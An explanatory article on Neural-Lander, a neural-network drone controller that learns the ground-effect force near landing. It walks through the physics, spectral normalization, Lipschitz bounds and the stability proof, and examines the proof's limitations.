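# Neural-Lander (2019): Guanya Shi and colleagues' neural-network controller for landing drones

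## The landing problem and the conventional controller

Neural-Lander is a flight controller for quadrotors, drones with four rotors, that uses a neural network to make flight more precise close to the ground, especially during landing. Guanya Shi, Xichen Shi and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Neural Lander*. Most of the controller is a conventional tracking law. The designers fit the network's many adjustable numbers to recorded flight data so that it predicts the aerodynamic force the conventional equations leave out. The controller then corrects its thrust by that amount. Shi and colleagues also limited how sharply the network's output can change, using spectral normalization, and used that limit to prove a bound on how far the drone can stray from its path.

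The work came mainly from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Guanya Shi, Xichen Shi and Michael O'Connell, then doctoral students there, contributed equally. Their co-authors were Rose Yu of Northeastern University, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli of the University of California, Irvine, and the Caltech professors Animashree Anandkumar, Yisong Yue and Soon-Jo Chung. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2018 and presented it at the robotics conference ICRA on 22 May 2019. According to Caltech, its Center for Autonomous Systems and Technologies and the defence company Raytheon funded the work, and Chung and his colleagues filed a patent on the system.

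### Why the last few centimetres are difficult

A rotor produces lift by pushing air downward. Near the ground, that air has to turn sideways, so pressure builds beneath the drone and the same rotor speed yields more lift. Engineers call the resulting changes in lift and drag near a surface "ground effect". A landing drone therefore meets an upward force that generally grows as it descends, along with turbulence from four streams of air bouncing off the floor. According to Caltech, drones typically wobble and inch downward until the power is cut, then drop the remaining distance. Unmodified conventional controllers often leave the drone hovering 10 to 15 centimetres above the ground.

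In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured a levelling torque as well as extra lift. When a drone tilts near the floor, the rotors on the low side gain more thrust than those on the high side, which twists the drone back towards horizontal and can set off oscillations. Fast forward flight reduces the extra lift, because some of the high-pressure air escapes from under the drone.

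### The forces on a quadrotor

The drone's position p and velocity v are vectors in a frame fixed to the room. A rotation matrix R represents its attitude, or orientation, by converting directions fixed to the drone's body into directions fixed to the room. Each rotor's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed, so the total thrust is T = c_T(n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²), where n₁ to n₄ are the rotor speeds and c_T is a constant that Shi and colleagues measured on a test bench. This thrust points along the drone's own upward axis, so a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

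Newton's second law then reads:

m·dv/dt = m·g + R·f_u + f_a

The left side is mass times acceleration. On the right, m·g is the weight, with g pointing down. The vector f_u = (0, 0, T) is the rotor thrust in the drone's own frame, and R converts it to the room's frame. The last term, f_a, is the residual force, which is what remains after subtracting weight and bench-measured thrust from the total force. Without f_a, the equation is the translational part of the nominal model, the standard rigid-body description of the drone.

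Because f_a is a remainder, it includes air drag and the effect of any error in c_T as well as ground effect. The nominal model treats c_T as constant, although c_T varies with rotor speed.

A second equation governs rotation and includes a residual torque. Shi and colleagues did not try to predict that torque in their experiments. They argued that attitude changes little during take-off and landing, and assumed only that the torque stays within bounds. Yang and colleagues are less comfortable with this choice. They think the attitude gains in the Neural-Lander controller can damp the oscillations that the levelling torque causes, but that gains chosen for flight near the ground may reduce accuracy higher up.

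The controller also separates translation from rotation, as Shi (2023) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Reliable Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments*. A position controller computes the force vector that the drone needs. The direction of that vector sets the desired attitude, and a separate, faster attitude controller turns the drone to match. A final step converts the desired thrust and torques into four rotor speeds. Most of the difficulty in landing therefore lies in the position controller, which has to compute the right force while f_a is unknown.

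### The classical formula and its limits

One way to deal with f_a is to calculate it. The usual starting point is a helicopter study, Cheeseman and Bennett (1955), in *The effect of the ground on a helicopter rotor in forward flight*, which offered an approximate method for estimating the ground's effect on a rotor's lift and found reasonable agreement with flight tests on several helicopters. The method places an imaginary mirror image of the rotor's flow below the ground. For a hovering rotor, the result is that thrust near the ground equals thrust in open air multiplied by

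1 / (1 − μ(D/8z)²)

where D is the rotor's diameter, z its height above the ground, and μ a coefficient equal to 1 for a single rotor.

For one rotor with an assumed diameter of 0.23 m, D/8z is about 0.144 at z = 0.2 m and the multiplier is about 1.02, so the ground adds 2 per cent to the thrust. At 0.1 m the multiplier is 1.09, and at 0.05 m it is 1.49, so this halving of the height makes the extra thrust more than five times as large. The formula breaks down a little lower, since its denominator reaches zero at z = D/8, here just under 0.03 m. Newman (2011), in *Modelling Ground Effect (Cheeseman & Bennet + Leishman)*, gives the same limit as one quarter of the rotor's radius.

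Researchers still use the formula when a rough figure is enough. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies it in a simulated benchmark for a palm-sized quadrotor flying 2 to 7 centimetres above the ground. The extra lift in that benchmark ranges from 0.65 to 8.6 per cent of the drone's weight, and the controller has no model of it.

The formula has two weaknesses for landing a real quadrotor. First, it assumes steady flow. It includes height but not vertical speed or time, whereas a descending drone moves through air that its own rotors have just disturbed. An extension to forward flight, which Newman attributes to Leishman, multiplies the squared term by cos²χ, where χ is the angle at which the rotor's wake leans back, but it covers only steady cruising, not manoeuvres. Shi and colleagues' main criticism of existing theoretical models is that their derivations assume steady flow, while most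 practical cases are unsteady.

The other weakness is that with four rotors, μ no longer has a known value and someone has to tune it, which may not be enough. Tanabe, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical Investigation of Quad Rotors in Ground Effect*, simulated the airflow around four hovering rotors, each 38 centimetres across, and adjusted blade pitch to hold the thrust constant. At low heights, a strong upward current formed in the middle of the drone and ran into the rotors. Thrust fluctuated much more at a height of 0.4 rotor diameters than at 3 diameters. The power needed to hover fell steadily closer to the ground for a single rotor, but with four it rose again at some heights where air recirculated through the rotors. Adding a central body to the simulated drone changed the pattern again.

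Tanabe and colleagues also cite earlier work on rotor spacing by Kohno and others, who found that with gaps wider than about 0.3 of a rotor radius, total thrust first fell as the rotors descended, then rose abruptly below a height of one radius. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' statement that ground effect on a multirotor exceeds the sum of the effects on its separate rotors, though both may be right for different airframes and heights. *Hoverflie* (2026) describes a multirotor with shrouds that let it work as a hovercraft, and reports a pronounced dip in thrust as the craft leaves ground effect. The Cheeseman–Bennett curve cannot reproduce this dip for any positive μ, because its multiplier stays above 1 and only falls with height.

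When Neural-Lander appeared, there was little data on ground effect in multirotors. Riccardi, Giurato and Lovera (2017) observed in *A dynamic analysis of ground effect for a quadrotor platform* that ground effect had been studied extensively for full-scale helicopters but had received little attention for multirotors, and they followed their static tests with tests on a moving quadrotor. Sánchez-Cuevas, Heredia Benot and Ollero Baturone (2017) adapted the helicopter formula to multirotors by adding correction terms in *Characterization of the Aerodynamic Ground Effect and Its Influence in Multirotor Control*.

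### The baseline controller and its steady error

A controller can leave f_a out of its calculations and rely on feedback instead. The baseline controller in *Neural Lander* does this, and Neural-Lander adds a prediction of f_a to the same controller.

Write p_d for the desired position at each moment and p̃ = p − p_d for the position error. The controller combines position and velocity errors into a single quantity, the composite error:

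s = dp̃/dt + Λp̃

Λ is a matrix of positive gains, or a single positive number for vertical motion alone. When s is zero, dp̃/dt = −Λp̃, so the position error decays exponentially. With Λ = 2 per second, the error shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size every half second. A controller that drives s to zero therefore drives the position error to zero as well.

The composite error s also equals v − v_r, where v_r = dp_d/dt − Λp̃ is the reference velocity. The reference velocity is the velocity of the desired path plus a correction back towards that path. With Λ = 2, a drone that should be hovering but is 10 centimetres too high has a reference velocity of 20 centimetres per second downward.

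The baseline controller then asks the rotors for the force

f_d = m·dv_r/dt − m·g − K_v·s

The first two terms are feedforward: they supply the acceleration that the reference velocity calls for and hold up the drone's weight, without waiting for an error to appear. The last term is feedback, a push against the composite error in proportion to the gain K_v. If the rotors deliver exactly this force, f_d takes the place of R·f_u in Newton's law, the weight cancels, and what remains is

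m·ds/dt + K_v·s = f_a

With no residual force, s would die away. With a constant one, s settles at f_a/K_v. A drone hovering at rest has no velocity error, so s is then simply Λp̃, and the height error is

p̃ = f_a / (K_v·Λ)

Let K_v be 6 kg/s, Λ be 2 per second, and the unmodelled lift be 1.5 N, which are invented but plausible values. The lift is then roughly a tenth of the weight of the 1.47 kg drone that Shi and colleagues flew. The drone stops 1.5/(6 × 2) = 0.125 m above its target and stays there, because the feedback term pushes down hard enough to balance the extra lift only when the error is that large. Higher gains would shrink the gap, but they would also amplify sensor noise and make the drone more prone to oscillate when its motors respond late, so an engineer cannot raise them indefinitely.

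The textbook cure for a steady offset is an integral term, which adds up the position error over time and pushes harder the longer the error lasts. Shi and colleagues built this variant too, with the reference velocity

v_r = dp_d/dt − 2Λp̃ − Λ²∫p̃ dt

The drone can now come to rest with p̃ = 0 because the accumulated integral supplies the opposing force. In the example, the integral has to reach f_a/(K_v·Λ²) = 0.0625 metre-seconds, equivalent to a 12.5-centimetre error lasting half a second. This works for holding one position, but near the ground the residual force changes with height, and the integral reflects only past errors. When a drone flies off the edge of a table, it loses the extra lift almost at once, but the integral keeps pushing it down until new errors reduce the stored value. A larger integral gain makes the controller react sooner but can cause overshoot. In their flights,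 Shi and colleagues found that performance was sensitive to this gain, especially when the drone had to follow a moving target. They refer readers to a video and report no tracking figures for the integral variant, so it is unclear how well a carefully tuned version would have done.

### Why a neural network, and what stood in the way

A controller that could predict f_a well could subtract the prediction from f_d in advance, so that only the prediction error would cause an offset. Engineers had already tried this with theoretical ground-effect models, but any controller that relies on those models shares their limits. A neural network can in principle learn the force from flight data without assuming steady flow.

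Shi and colleagues name three obstacles to putting such a network in a flight controller. Networks need a lot of data, and real flight data is expensive. Their output can be unpredictable, which is dangerous in a feedback loop where each output affects the next input. They are also hard to analyse mathematically, so it is difficult to prove that a controller containing one is stable.

Earlier work had mostly avoided these obstacles. Punjani and Abbeel, for example, trained a network to model helicopter aerodynamics but did not design a controller with it. Several groups used networks to generate reference paths for an existing controller to follow, so the results depended heavily on that controller and on large amounts of labelled data. Others trained a network to act as the controller itself, an approach with a long history but few stability proofs. The closest theoretical precedent was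 a 2017 reinforcement-learning method by Berkenkamp and others, which had a stability proof but required dividing the space of possible states into a grid, which can take a lot of computation.

Learning only the residual force eases the first obstacle. In *Deep Residual Learning for Control*, a guest lecture at Caltech, Shi estimated that learning a quadrotor's complete dynamics takes about an hour of flight data, while learning the residual takes about five minutes. Shi and colleagues limited the network's sensitivity and included a stability proof to address the other two obstacles.

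In his thesis, written some years after the paper, Shi explains why he thought a proof was worthwhile. Learning systems had done well at games and at tasks such as solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, where a strange move does little harm, but in aviation a mistake can be fatal. Shi cites about 7 deaths per billion miles in human-driven cars in the United States and 0.07 in aeroplanes, a record that took the industry decades to build. He also recalls an aerospace director who visited Caltech and wanted to use deep learning to design, manufacture and operate aircraft, but needed "some guarantees."

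## The network that predicts the missing force

### From a flight recording to training data

No sensor on the drone measures the residual force f_a, so Shi and colleagues worked it out from a recorded flight. An expert pilot flew their drone, an Intel Aero, by hand in one continuous flight of about 350 seconds. For the first 250 seconds, the pilot manoeuvred at heights between 0.05 and 1.50 metres to capture ground effect. For the last 100 seconds, the pilot moved the drone randomly in all three directions to capture other forces, such as air drag, and to cover as wide a range of states as possible.

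Seventeen motion-capture cameras followed eight reflective markers on the drone and supplied its position, velocity and attitude 100 times a second. Each training example pairs the drone's state and rotor commands at one moment with a label, the value of f_a at that moment. The label comes from rearranging Newton's law:

f_a = m·dv/dt − m·g − R·f_u

Suppose the 1.47 kg drone is hovering close to the floor. Its acceleration is zero and its weight is 14.4 N. If its rotor speeds correspond to only 13.0 N of thrust on the test bench, another upward force must supply the remaining 1.4 N, and that force is the label.

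Acceleration is the weak point in this calculation because it comes from differentiating the cameras' velocity readings, which amplifies noise. If the change between two readings 0.01 seconds apart is off by 1 millimetre per second, the acceleration is off by 0.1 m/s² and the label by about 0.15 N. In his thesis, Shi reports using a fifth-order differentiation method, which combines several neighbouring readings, and he treats the labels as noisy measurements of the true force.

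The thrust term introduces a different kind of error. Shi and colleagues took the thrust constant c_T from a bench test at 2,000 rpm but later plotted the network's predictions at 6,400 rpm, and any difference in c_T between those speeds becomes part of the label. This doesn't harm the controller, which uses the same c_T and so needs the same correction, but it ties the trained network to one set of motors and propellers.

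### Twelve numbers in, three out

The network takes 12 numbers as input: one for height, three for velocity, four for attitude and four for the rotor commands, which are squared rotor speeds. The attitude numbers are presumably a quaternion, a standard description of orientation. Horizontal position is left out because it makes no difference over a flat floor. Shi and colleagues added it only for a second network, trained on flights near a table. The network outputs the three components of the predicted force f̂_a.

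Between input and output are four hidden layers. Each multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds fixed offsets, and replaces every negative result with zero. That last operation has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. A fifth matrix turns the last hidden layer into the three force components. Leaving out the offsets, the whole network is

f̂_a(x) = W₅·φ(W₄·φ(W₃·φ(W₂·φ(W₁·x))))

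where x is the list of 12 inputs, W₁ to W₅ are the weight matrices and φ is the ReLU operation. According to Shi, the networks in his thesis generally have fewer than 100,000 weights, which is small by the standards of deep learning.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average gap between predicted and labelled force. That goal alone allows the prediction to change sharply between training examples, which would be hazardous in a feedback loop. Shi and colleagues therefore limited how much the network's output could change in response to a given change in its input.

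### Limiting the network's sensitivity

The measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars denote the length of a vector. If L is 0.5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.05.

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix W is its spectral norm σ(W), the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. It equals W's largest singular value. A bound for the whole network follows in three steps.

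1. Take two inputs x and x′. After the first matrix they differ by W₁(x − x′), whose length is at most σ(W₁)·‖x − x′‖. The offsets are the same for both inputs, so they cancel.
2. ReLU cannot push two numbers further apart. If both are positive it leaves their difference alone, if both are negative it makes the difference zero, and if they have opposite signs it shrinks the difference.
3. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the spectral norms multiply.

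The result is

‖f̂_a(x) − f̂_a(x′)‖ ≤ σ(W₅)·σ(W₄)·σ(W₃)·σ(W₂)·σ(W₁)·‖x − x′‖

The network's Lipschitz constant stays below a target γ if each of the five weight matrices has a spectral norm below the fifth root of γ. For γ = 0.5, that limit is about 0.87.

Shi's thesis sets out the training procedure:

1. Pick a random batch of examples from the flight data.
2. Change all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the prediction error on that batch.
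3. Compute the spectral norm of each weight matrix.
4. If a matrix exceeds the limit, multiply it by the limit divided by its norm. Leave the other matrices alone.
5. Repeat until the weights settle.

A matrix whose norm has grown to 1.2 would be multiplied by 0.87/1.2, or about 0.73, which keeps its weights in the same proportions to one another.

The 2019 paper gives a slightly different rule, which rescales every matrix to exactly the limit, so a matrix with norm 0.4 would grow to 0.87. O'Connell's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Robust Learning-Based Control* (2023), repeats this rule. Both rules guarantee the same bound. Shi prefers to scale back only the matrices that are too large. He found this easier to tune and slightly better in performance, but he gives no figures for the difference.

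The technique came from image generation. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) to stabilize the training of a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from artificial ones while a second network is trained to fool it. They rescaled every layer's weights so that its norm was exactly 1. Their training step also accounts for this rescaling when computing how to change the weights, which they show discourages a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. Shi's procedure rescales the weights after changing them, so the rescaling doesn't affect that change.

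Miyato and colleagues also needed a way to estimate the spectral norms of large matrices with little computation. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. Shi's team could compute the norms directly because its matrices were small.

### How loose the bound is

The product of the norms is always an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two numbers and divides the second by 10 (the matrix diag(1, 0.1)), and the next divides the first by 10 and keeps the second (diag(0.1, 1)). Each matrix has spectral norm 1, so the bound is 1. Together they divide both numbers by 10, so the true constant is 0.1. For two matrices, the bound is exact only if the first maps the direction it stretches most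 onto the direction the second stretches most.

ReLU is another reason the product of norms can exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026), by Shi, Chen and colleagues, a separate group of statisticians and mathematicians, gives the example of a tent-shaped function that rises with slope 1 from 0 to ½ and falls with slope −1 from ½ to 1. A ReLU network can represent it with two hidden units, one for each side of the tent. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of norms is 2 because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens. Chaining m copies of this network leaves the function unchanged but raises the bound to 2^m.

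The guarantee holds even if the bound is loose, because the network's true Lipschitz constant can't exceed the bound. But a loose bound restricts the network more than necessary. A designer who sets γ = 0.5 may get a network whose true constant is at most 0.1, and which fits the data less well than a network with a true constant of 0.5 would.

Shi acknowledges this in his thesis and notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for networks in general. Tighter estimates exist, including one by Fazlyab and others from 2019 that uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. Shi judged such methods too slow to run inside the training loop, and considered the looseness acceptable because his networks were small. Slowness is a good reason not to use the tighter methods during training, but a less convincing reason never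 to use them, because a small network is also the easiest kind to check once after training.

More recent work offers several ways to reduce the slack:

- **Tighter calculation.** *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) builds on the semidefinite method. It replaces each activation function with limits on its slope (0 and 1 for ReLU) and finds the smallest Lipschitz bound consistent with them. It also restricts one matrix in the calculation to diagonal form, which avoids known counterexamples to a more general version.
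- **Counting only units that can be active together.** Shi, Chen and colleagues modify the product of norms so that it ignores pairs of units that are exact opposites. For the tent function the new bound is exactly 1, however many copies are chained. They add the bound to the training objective as a penalty, and in their numerical tests the resulting networks were less sensitive than unpenalized ones and about as accurate.
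- **Layers with a built-in limit.** Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review methods in which a fixed formula turns freely adjustable parameters into a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many of these formulas produce orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A product of square orthogonal matrices also preserves length, so the mismatch in the two-matrix example cannot arise, although ReLU can still introduce slack. Other designs, such as "Sandwich" layers, include the activation function in the formula.

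The built-in limits would suit a drone's small onboard computer, because for ordinary layers the final weights can be computed once and stored. Control researchers already use them. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) combines such layers with a chosen overall limit to learn the energy-like functions that engineers use to prove stability. Brau and colleagues do not rank the designs, because the best choice depends on the available memory, computing power and architecture.

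*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) still uses the simple product, with a procedure close to Shi's that scales the weights back after each training step. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a continuing trade-off: power iteration takes little computation but can give a loose bound for the whole network, while some methods that estimate sensitivity more closely give no formal guarantee.

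### The cost of a small limit

Even if the bound were exact, no choice of weights would let the network follow a true force that changes faster than γ allows. Suppose the residual force falls by 1.5 N as the drone climbs 20 centimetres. With height in metres and force in newtons, a network with γ = 0.5 can change its prediction by at most 0.1 N over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 0.7 N at the bottom or top of the climb.

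The 12 inputs mix metres, metres per second and squared rotor speeds, so a single value of γ means little until the designer fixes a scale for each. If height were expressed in centimetres, for instance, the same network could change by 0.5 N per centimetre. The controller's calculation of rotor commands needs low sensitivity only to the rotor inputs, so the designer can choose a scale for height that allows more sensitivity to it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* includes such scaling factors explicitly in its bound. Shi and colleagues give neither the scaling nor the value of γ they used, so a reader cannot tell how tight their limit was in physical terms.

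In his thesis, Shi expects the learning error to rise if γ becomes too small, especially where the true force changes abruptly. He saw no such rise in his experiments, and he reports that the limited network learned even better than one without a limit. This is plausible with six minutes of noisy data, because limiting the network's sensitivity also stops it from fitting the noise. He does not give error figures for the two networks.

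### How well the network predicts

Shi and colleagues plotted the vertical force that the trained network and the classical ground-effect formula each predict at different heights for a level drone with zero velocity, along with values measured in hovering flight. The network's predictions are much closer to the measurements than the formula's.

This is good evidence that the network captured how the force varies with height on this drone. It is weaker evidence for the claim that the network handles unsteady flow, because hovering is the nearly steady case the formula was meant for. Unlike the formula, the network takes velocity as an input. But it receives only the current state, so it cannot distinguish two moments that differ only in the air currents left over from earlier motion. Shi and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the hovering measurements out of the training data.

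A second plot fixes the height at 0.2 metres and varies the rotor speed. The predicted force rises with rotor speed, as the thrust coefficient did on the test bench. This supports the idea that the network corrects for the constant c_T as well as for ground effect.

Shi and colleagues trained one network with spectral normalization and one without to see what it contributed. They then drew a heatmap of each network's predicted vertical force against height and vertical speed. The training flight included vertical speeds between −1 and 1 m/s, where negative values mean descent. The heatmaps extend to −2 m/s, so they also show predictions for descents at 1 to 2 m/s, which neither network was trained on.

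The normalized network's map is much smoother. Its predicted upward force grows as the drone gets lower, consistent with ground effect. The force also grows during descent and falls during ascent, consistent with air drag, which opposes the motion. These patterns continue at faster descent speeds. Shi and colleagues conclude that the normalized network "can also generalize to new input domains".

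The heatmaps support only part of that conclusion. They show that the prediction stays smooth outside the training data, but not that it stays accurate, because they include no measured forces for descents at 1 to 2 m/s. A smooth prediction can easily be wrong. For example, if drag grows with the square of speed and is 0.2 N at 1 m/s, it is 0.8 N at 2 m/s, but a network that extended the slope at 1 m/s in a straight line would predict 0.6 N.

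The mathematics has the same gap. Suppose the network's error at some training point is e, and the true force has its own Lipschitz constant L_f. At a distance d from that point, the error can be as large as

e + (γ + L_f)·d

Spectral normalization limits γ, but L_f depends on the air, and Shi and colleagues did not measure L_f. They also cite a 2017 theorem by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which links small spectral norms to better performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. The theorem does not cover a descent at twice the fastest recorded speed, which comes from a different distribution. Brau and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, noting that a Lipschitz certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

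A controller benefits from smooth force estimates. A steady error of 0.2 N leaves a small offset that feedback can keep in check, but an estimate that jumps by several newtons between neighbouring states can throw the drone off course. Shi and colleagues report that flying with the unnormalized network could produce "unexpected controller outputs leading to crash", which they take as a sign that normalization is necessary.

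Shi and colleagues do not say how many flights they made with an unrestricted network, how many ended in a crash, or what the drone was doing at the time. O'Connell, who led the hardware experiments, mentions the crashes in his thesis but also gives no numbers. The crashes show that an unrestricted network can be dangerous in this controller, but not how often it fails or whether a simpler remedy, such as a smaller network or a general penalty on large weights, would also have prevented them.

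## The control law and what its proof guarantees

### Subtracting the prediction

Neural-Lander asks the rotors for the same force as the baseline controller, minus the network's prediction:

f_d = m·dv_r/dt − m·g − K_v·s − f̂_a

If the network predicts 1.5 N of extra lift near the floor, the controller asks for 1.5 N less upward force. Putting this f_d into Newton's law leaves

m·ds/dt + K_v·s = f_a − f̂_a

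The prediction error now replaces the whole residual force. In the earlier hovering example, a prediction error of 0.3 N would leave the drone 0.3/(6 × 2) = 0.025 m above its target, instead of 0.125 m.

The controller then converts the desired force into four rotor commands. The force's component along the rotors' current axis k̂ sets the desired thrust, and the attitude controller supplies three desired torques, τ_d. A 4×4 matrix B₀, built from the bench-test constants and the length of the drone's arms, converts the four squared rotor speeds u into thrust and torques. Multiplying the desired thrust and torques by its inverse, B₀⁻¹, therefore gives the squared speeds to command.

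### Why the calculation is circular

The rotor commands are also inputs to the network, because the residual force depends on how fast the rotors turn. The controller therefore needs f̂_a to compute u, and needs u to compute f̂_a. Write f̄_d for the desired force before the subtraction and ζ for the network's other inputs (height, velocity and attitude). The equation to solve is

B₀·u = [ (f̄_d − f̂_a(ζ, u))·k̂ ; τ_d ]

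where the square brackets stack the thrust on top of the three torques. The unknown u appears on both sides, once inside a neural network, so no simple rearrangement isolates it.

Shi and colleagues got around this by giving the network the command from the previous time step:

u_k = B₀⁻¹·[ (f̄_d − f̂_a(ζ, u_{k−1}))·k̂ ; τ_d ]

This is a fixed-point iteration, which feeds each answer back in to get the next. The controller makes one pass per time step.

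Take vertical force alone. Suppose the drone needs 14.4 N in total and the network predicts an extra lift of 1 + 0.1T newtons at thrust T. The controller has to solve

T = 14.4 − (1 + 0.1T)

Starting from T = 14.4, successive passes give 11.96, 12.20 and 12.18. The exact answer is 13.4/1.1, or about 12.18. Each pass cuts the error to a tenth and reverses its sign.

With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.1, the exact answer is 6.09, but the iteration never converges to it. The first pass gives −3.88 N, a downward thrust that ordinary drone rotors cannot produce, and the error grows by 20% at every step.

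### When the iteration converges

The general condition has the same form. Let F be the calculation that turns the previous command into the new one, and let L_a be the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the command. Hold the drone's state still and compare two candidate commands, u and u′. The terms f̄_d and τ_d are the same for both, so they cancel, and only the difference between the two predictions remains. That difference is at most L_a·‖u − u′‖, and B₀⁻¹ can stretch it by at most its spectral norm σ(B₀⁻¹). Therefore

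‖F(u) − F(u′)‖ ≤ σ(B₀⁻¹)·L_a·‖u − u′‖

If σ(B₀⁻¹)·L_a is below 1, each pass brings any two candidates closer together. F is then a contraction, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, to which the iteration converges from any start. The theorem also requires F to map feasible commands to feasible commands. The paper's proof doesn't establish this condition, which could fail because real rotors have a top speed.

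Like γ, the condition depends on how the designer scales the network's inputs. If the designer divides squared rotor speeds by ten million before training, a limit of 0.5 on the network means 0.5 N per ten million units of squared speed, and the condition must use this converted figure. B₀ mixes thrust in newtons with torques in newton-metres, so expressing the torques in newton-centimetres can change σ(B₀⁻¹) even though the drone is the same.

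However, the prediction affects only the thrust, and for the paper's B₀ a short calculation shows that L_a/(2c_T) < 1 is enough, where c_T is the thrust constant. This condition is not in the paper. It does not depend on the torque units, and it is usually easier to meet because a small propeller's torque constant tends to be much smaller than its thrust constant when lengths are in metres.

Shi notes in his thesis that if the force were too steep to meet this condition, the controller would need a different solver, such as Newton's method, and that it is unclear how such a solver would affect the stability proof.

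### The theorem

Convergence with the drone held still says nothing yet about flight. For that, Shi and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The desired position, velocity and acceleration stay within fixed limits.
2. From one time step to the next, the command changes by at most ρ‖s‖, where ρ is a small positive number.
3. Over a bounded set of states and commands, the gap between true and predicted residual force never exceeds ε_m, the learning error bound.

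Let λ_min(K_v) and λ_min(Λ) be the smallest eigenvalues of the two gain matrices, which for diagonal matrices are simply the smallest gains. If λ_min(K_v) is greater than L_a·ρ, the theorem says that the position error converges exponentially to an error ball of radius

ε_m / ( λ_min(Λ)·(λ_min(K_v) − L_a·ρ) )

As an invented but plausible example, let K_v = 6 kg/s, Λ = 2 per second, ε_m = 0.3 N, L_a = 0.5 and ρ = 2 kg/s, with commands expressed in newtons of thrust. Then L_a·ρ is 1 kg/s, and the ball's radius is 0.3/(2 × 5) = 0.03 m. For a 1.47 kg drone, s decays at a rate of 5/1.47 = 3.4 per second. Using the previous command instead of the exact solution increases the ball's radius from 2.5 to 3 cm.

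The same theorem covers the baseline controller, which amounts to a network that always predicts zero. For the baseline, L_a is 0 and ε_m is the largest residual force. If that force is 1.5 N, the baseline's ball has a radius of 12.5 cm. Neural-Lander's guarantee is therefore better only if its learning error stays below 1.25 N.

A smaller Lipschitz limit reduces the L_a·ρ penalty but may raise ε_m. In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in a related controller, which combines the network with an observer that estimates the remaining disturbance during flight. They rescaled the network's inputs and outputs to a common spread and tried four limits. In ordinary landings, the average height error was 2.73 cm with a limit of 0.2, 0.71 cm with 0.5, 0.37 cm with 1 and 1.43 cm with 2. With a sloping surface near the landing spot, a limit of 0.5 worked best.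 They made only five landings per setting, and the spread in error was sometimes larger than the average.

### The proof, line by line

1. **Choose a measure of error.** Let V = ½m‖s‖². It has the form of kinetic energy and is zero only when s is zero. A function used in this way is a Lyapunov function: if V shrinks, so does the error.

2. **Write down how s changes.** The rotors carry out u_k, but the controller computed u_k from the prediction for u_{k−1}. So

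   m·ds/dt = −K_v·s + f_a(ζ, u_k) − f̂_a(ζ, u_{k−1})

3. **Split the mismatch in two.** Adding and subtracting f̂_a(ζ, u_k) gives

   m·ds/dt = −K_v·s + [f̂_a(ζ, u_k) − f̂_a(ζ, u_{k−1})] + ε

   The bracket is the cost of using an old command, and ε is the learning error.

4. **Bound each term.** The derivative of V is the dot product of s with the right-hand side. The feedback term contributes at most −λ_min(K_v)‖s‖². The Lipschitz limit and the second assumption keep the bracket below L_a·ρ‖s‖, and the third assumption keeps ε below ε_m. Together,

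   dV/dt ≤ −(λ_min(K_v) − L_a·ρ)‖s‖² + ε_m‖s‖

5. **Turn this into a statement about ‖s‖.** The derivative of V also equals m‖s‖ times the derivative of ‖s‖. Dividing by m‖s‖ gives

   d‖s‖/dt ≤ −a‖s‖ + ε_m/m, with a = (λ_min(K_v) − L_a·ρ)/m

6. **Solve it.** By a standard result called the comparison lemma, ‖s‖ stays below the solution of the corresponding equation:

   ‖s(t)‖ ≤ ‖s(0)‖·e^(−at) + ε_m/(λ_min(K_v) − L_a·ρ)

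7. **Pass from s to position.** By definition, dp̃/dt = −Λp̃ + s. The same argument shows that the position error ends up no larger than the final bound on ‖s‖ divided by λ_min(Λ).

The algebra is correct after two small corrections. The paper states the final errors as equalities, but the proof gives only upper limits. The paper also gives λ_min(Λ) as the rate at which the position error converges, but the smaller of λ_min(Λ) and *a* determines that rate. In the example, λ_min(Λ) is 2 per second and *a* is 3.4 per second, so the position error decays at about 2 per second.

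Shi's thesis extends the proof to robots whose effective mass varies with direction and posture. The extension multiplies the radius by the ratio of the largest to the smallest effective mass. That ratio is 1 for a drone's position.

### Nobody has measured the learning error bound

The theorem takes ε_m as given. El Mabsout (2025), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, calls this the strongest of the three assumptions, because the network has to predict well at points outside its training data. He cites adversarial examples, inputs that make a network fail badly, and says that whether the assumption is reasonable for a network with a Lipschitz limit needs further study. The objections that follow come from checking the proof itself, except where a source is named.

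The learning error has a finite bound ε_m on a closed, bounded set if the force and the prediction are both continuous. Showing that ε_m is small is harder, and spectral normalization alone cannot do it. For example, a network that always outputs zero meets every Lipschitz limit, but its learning error is the entire residual force.

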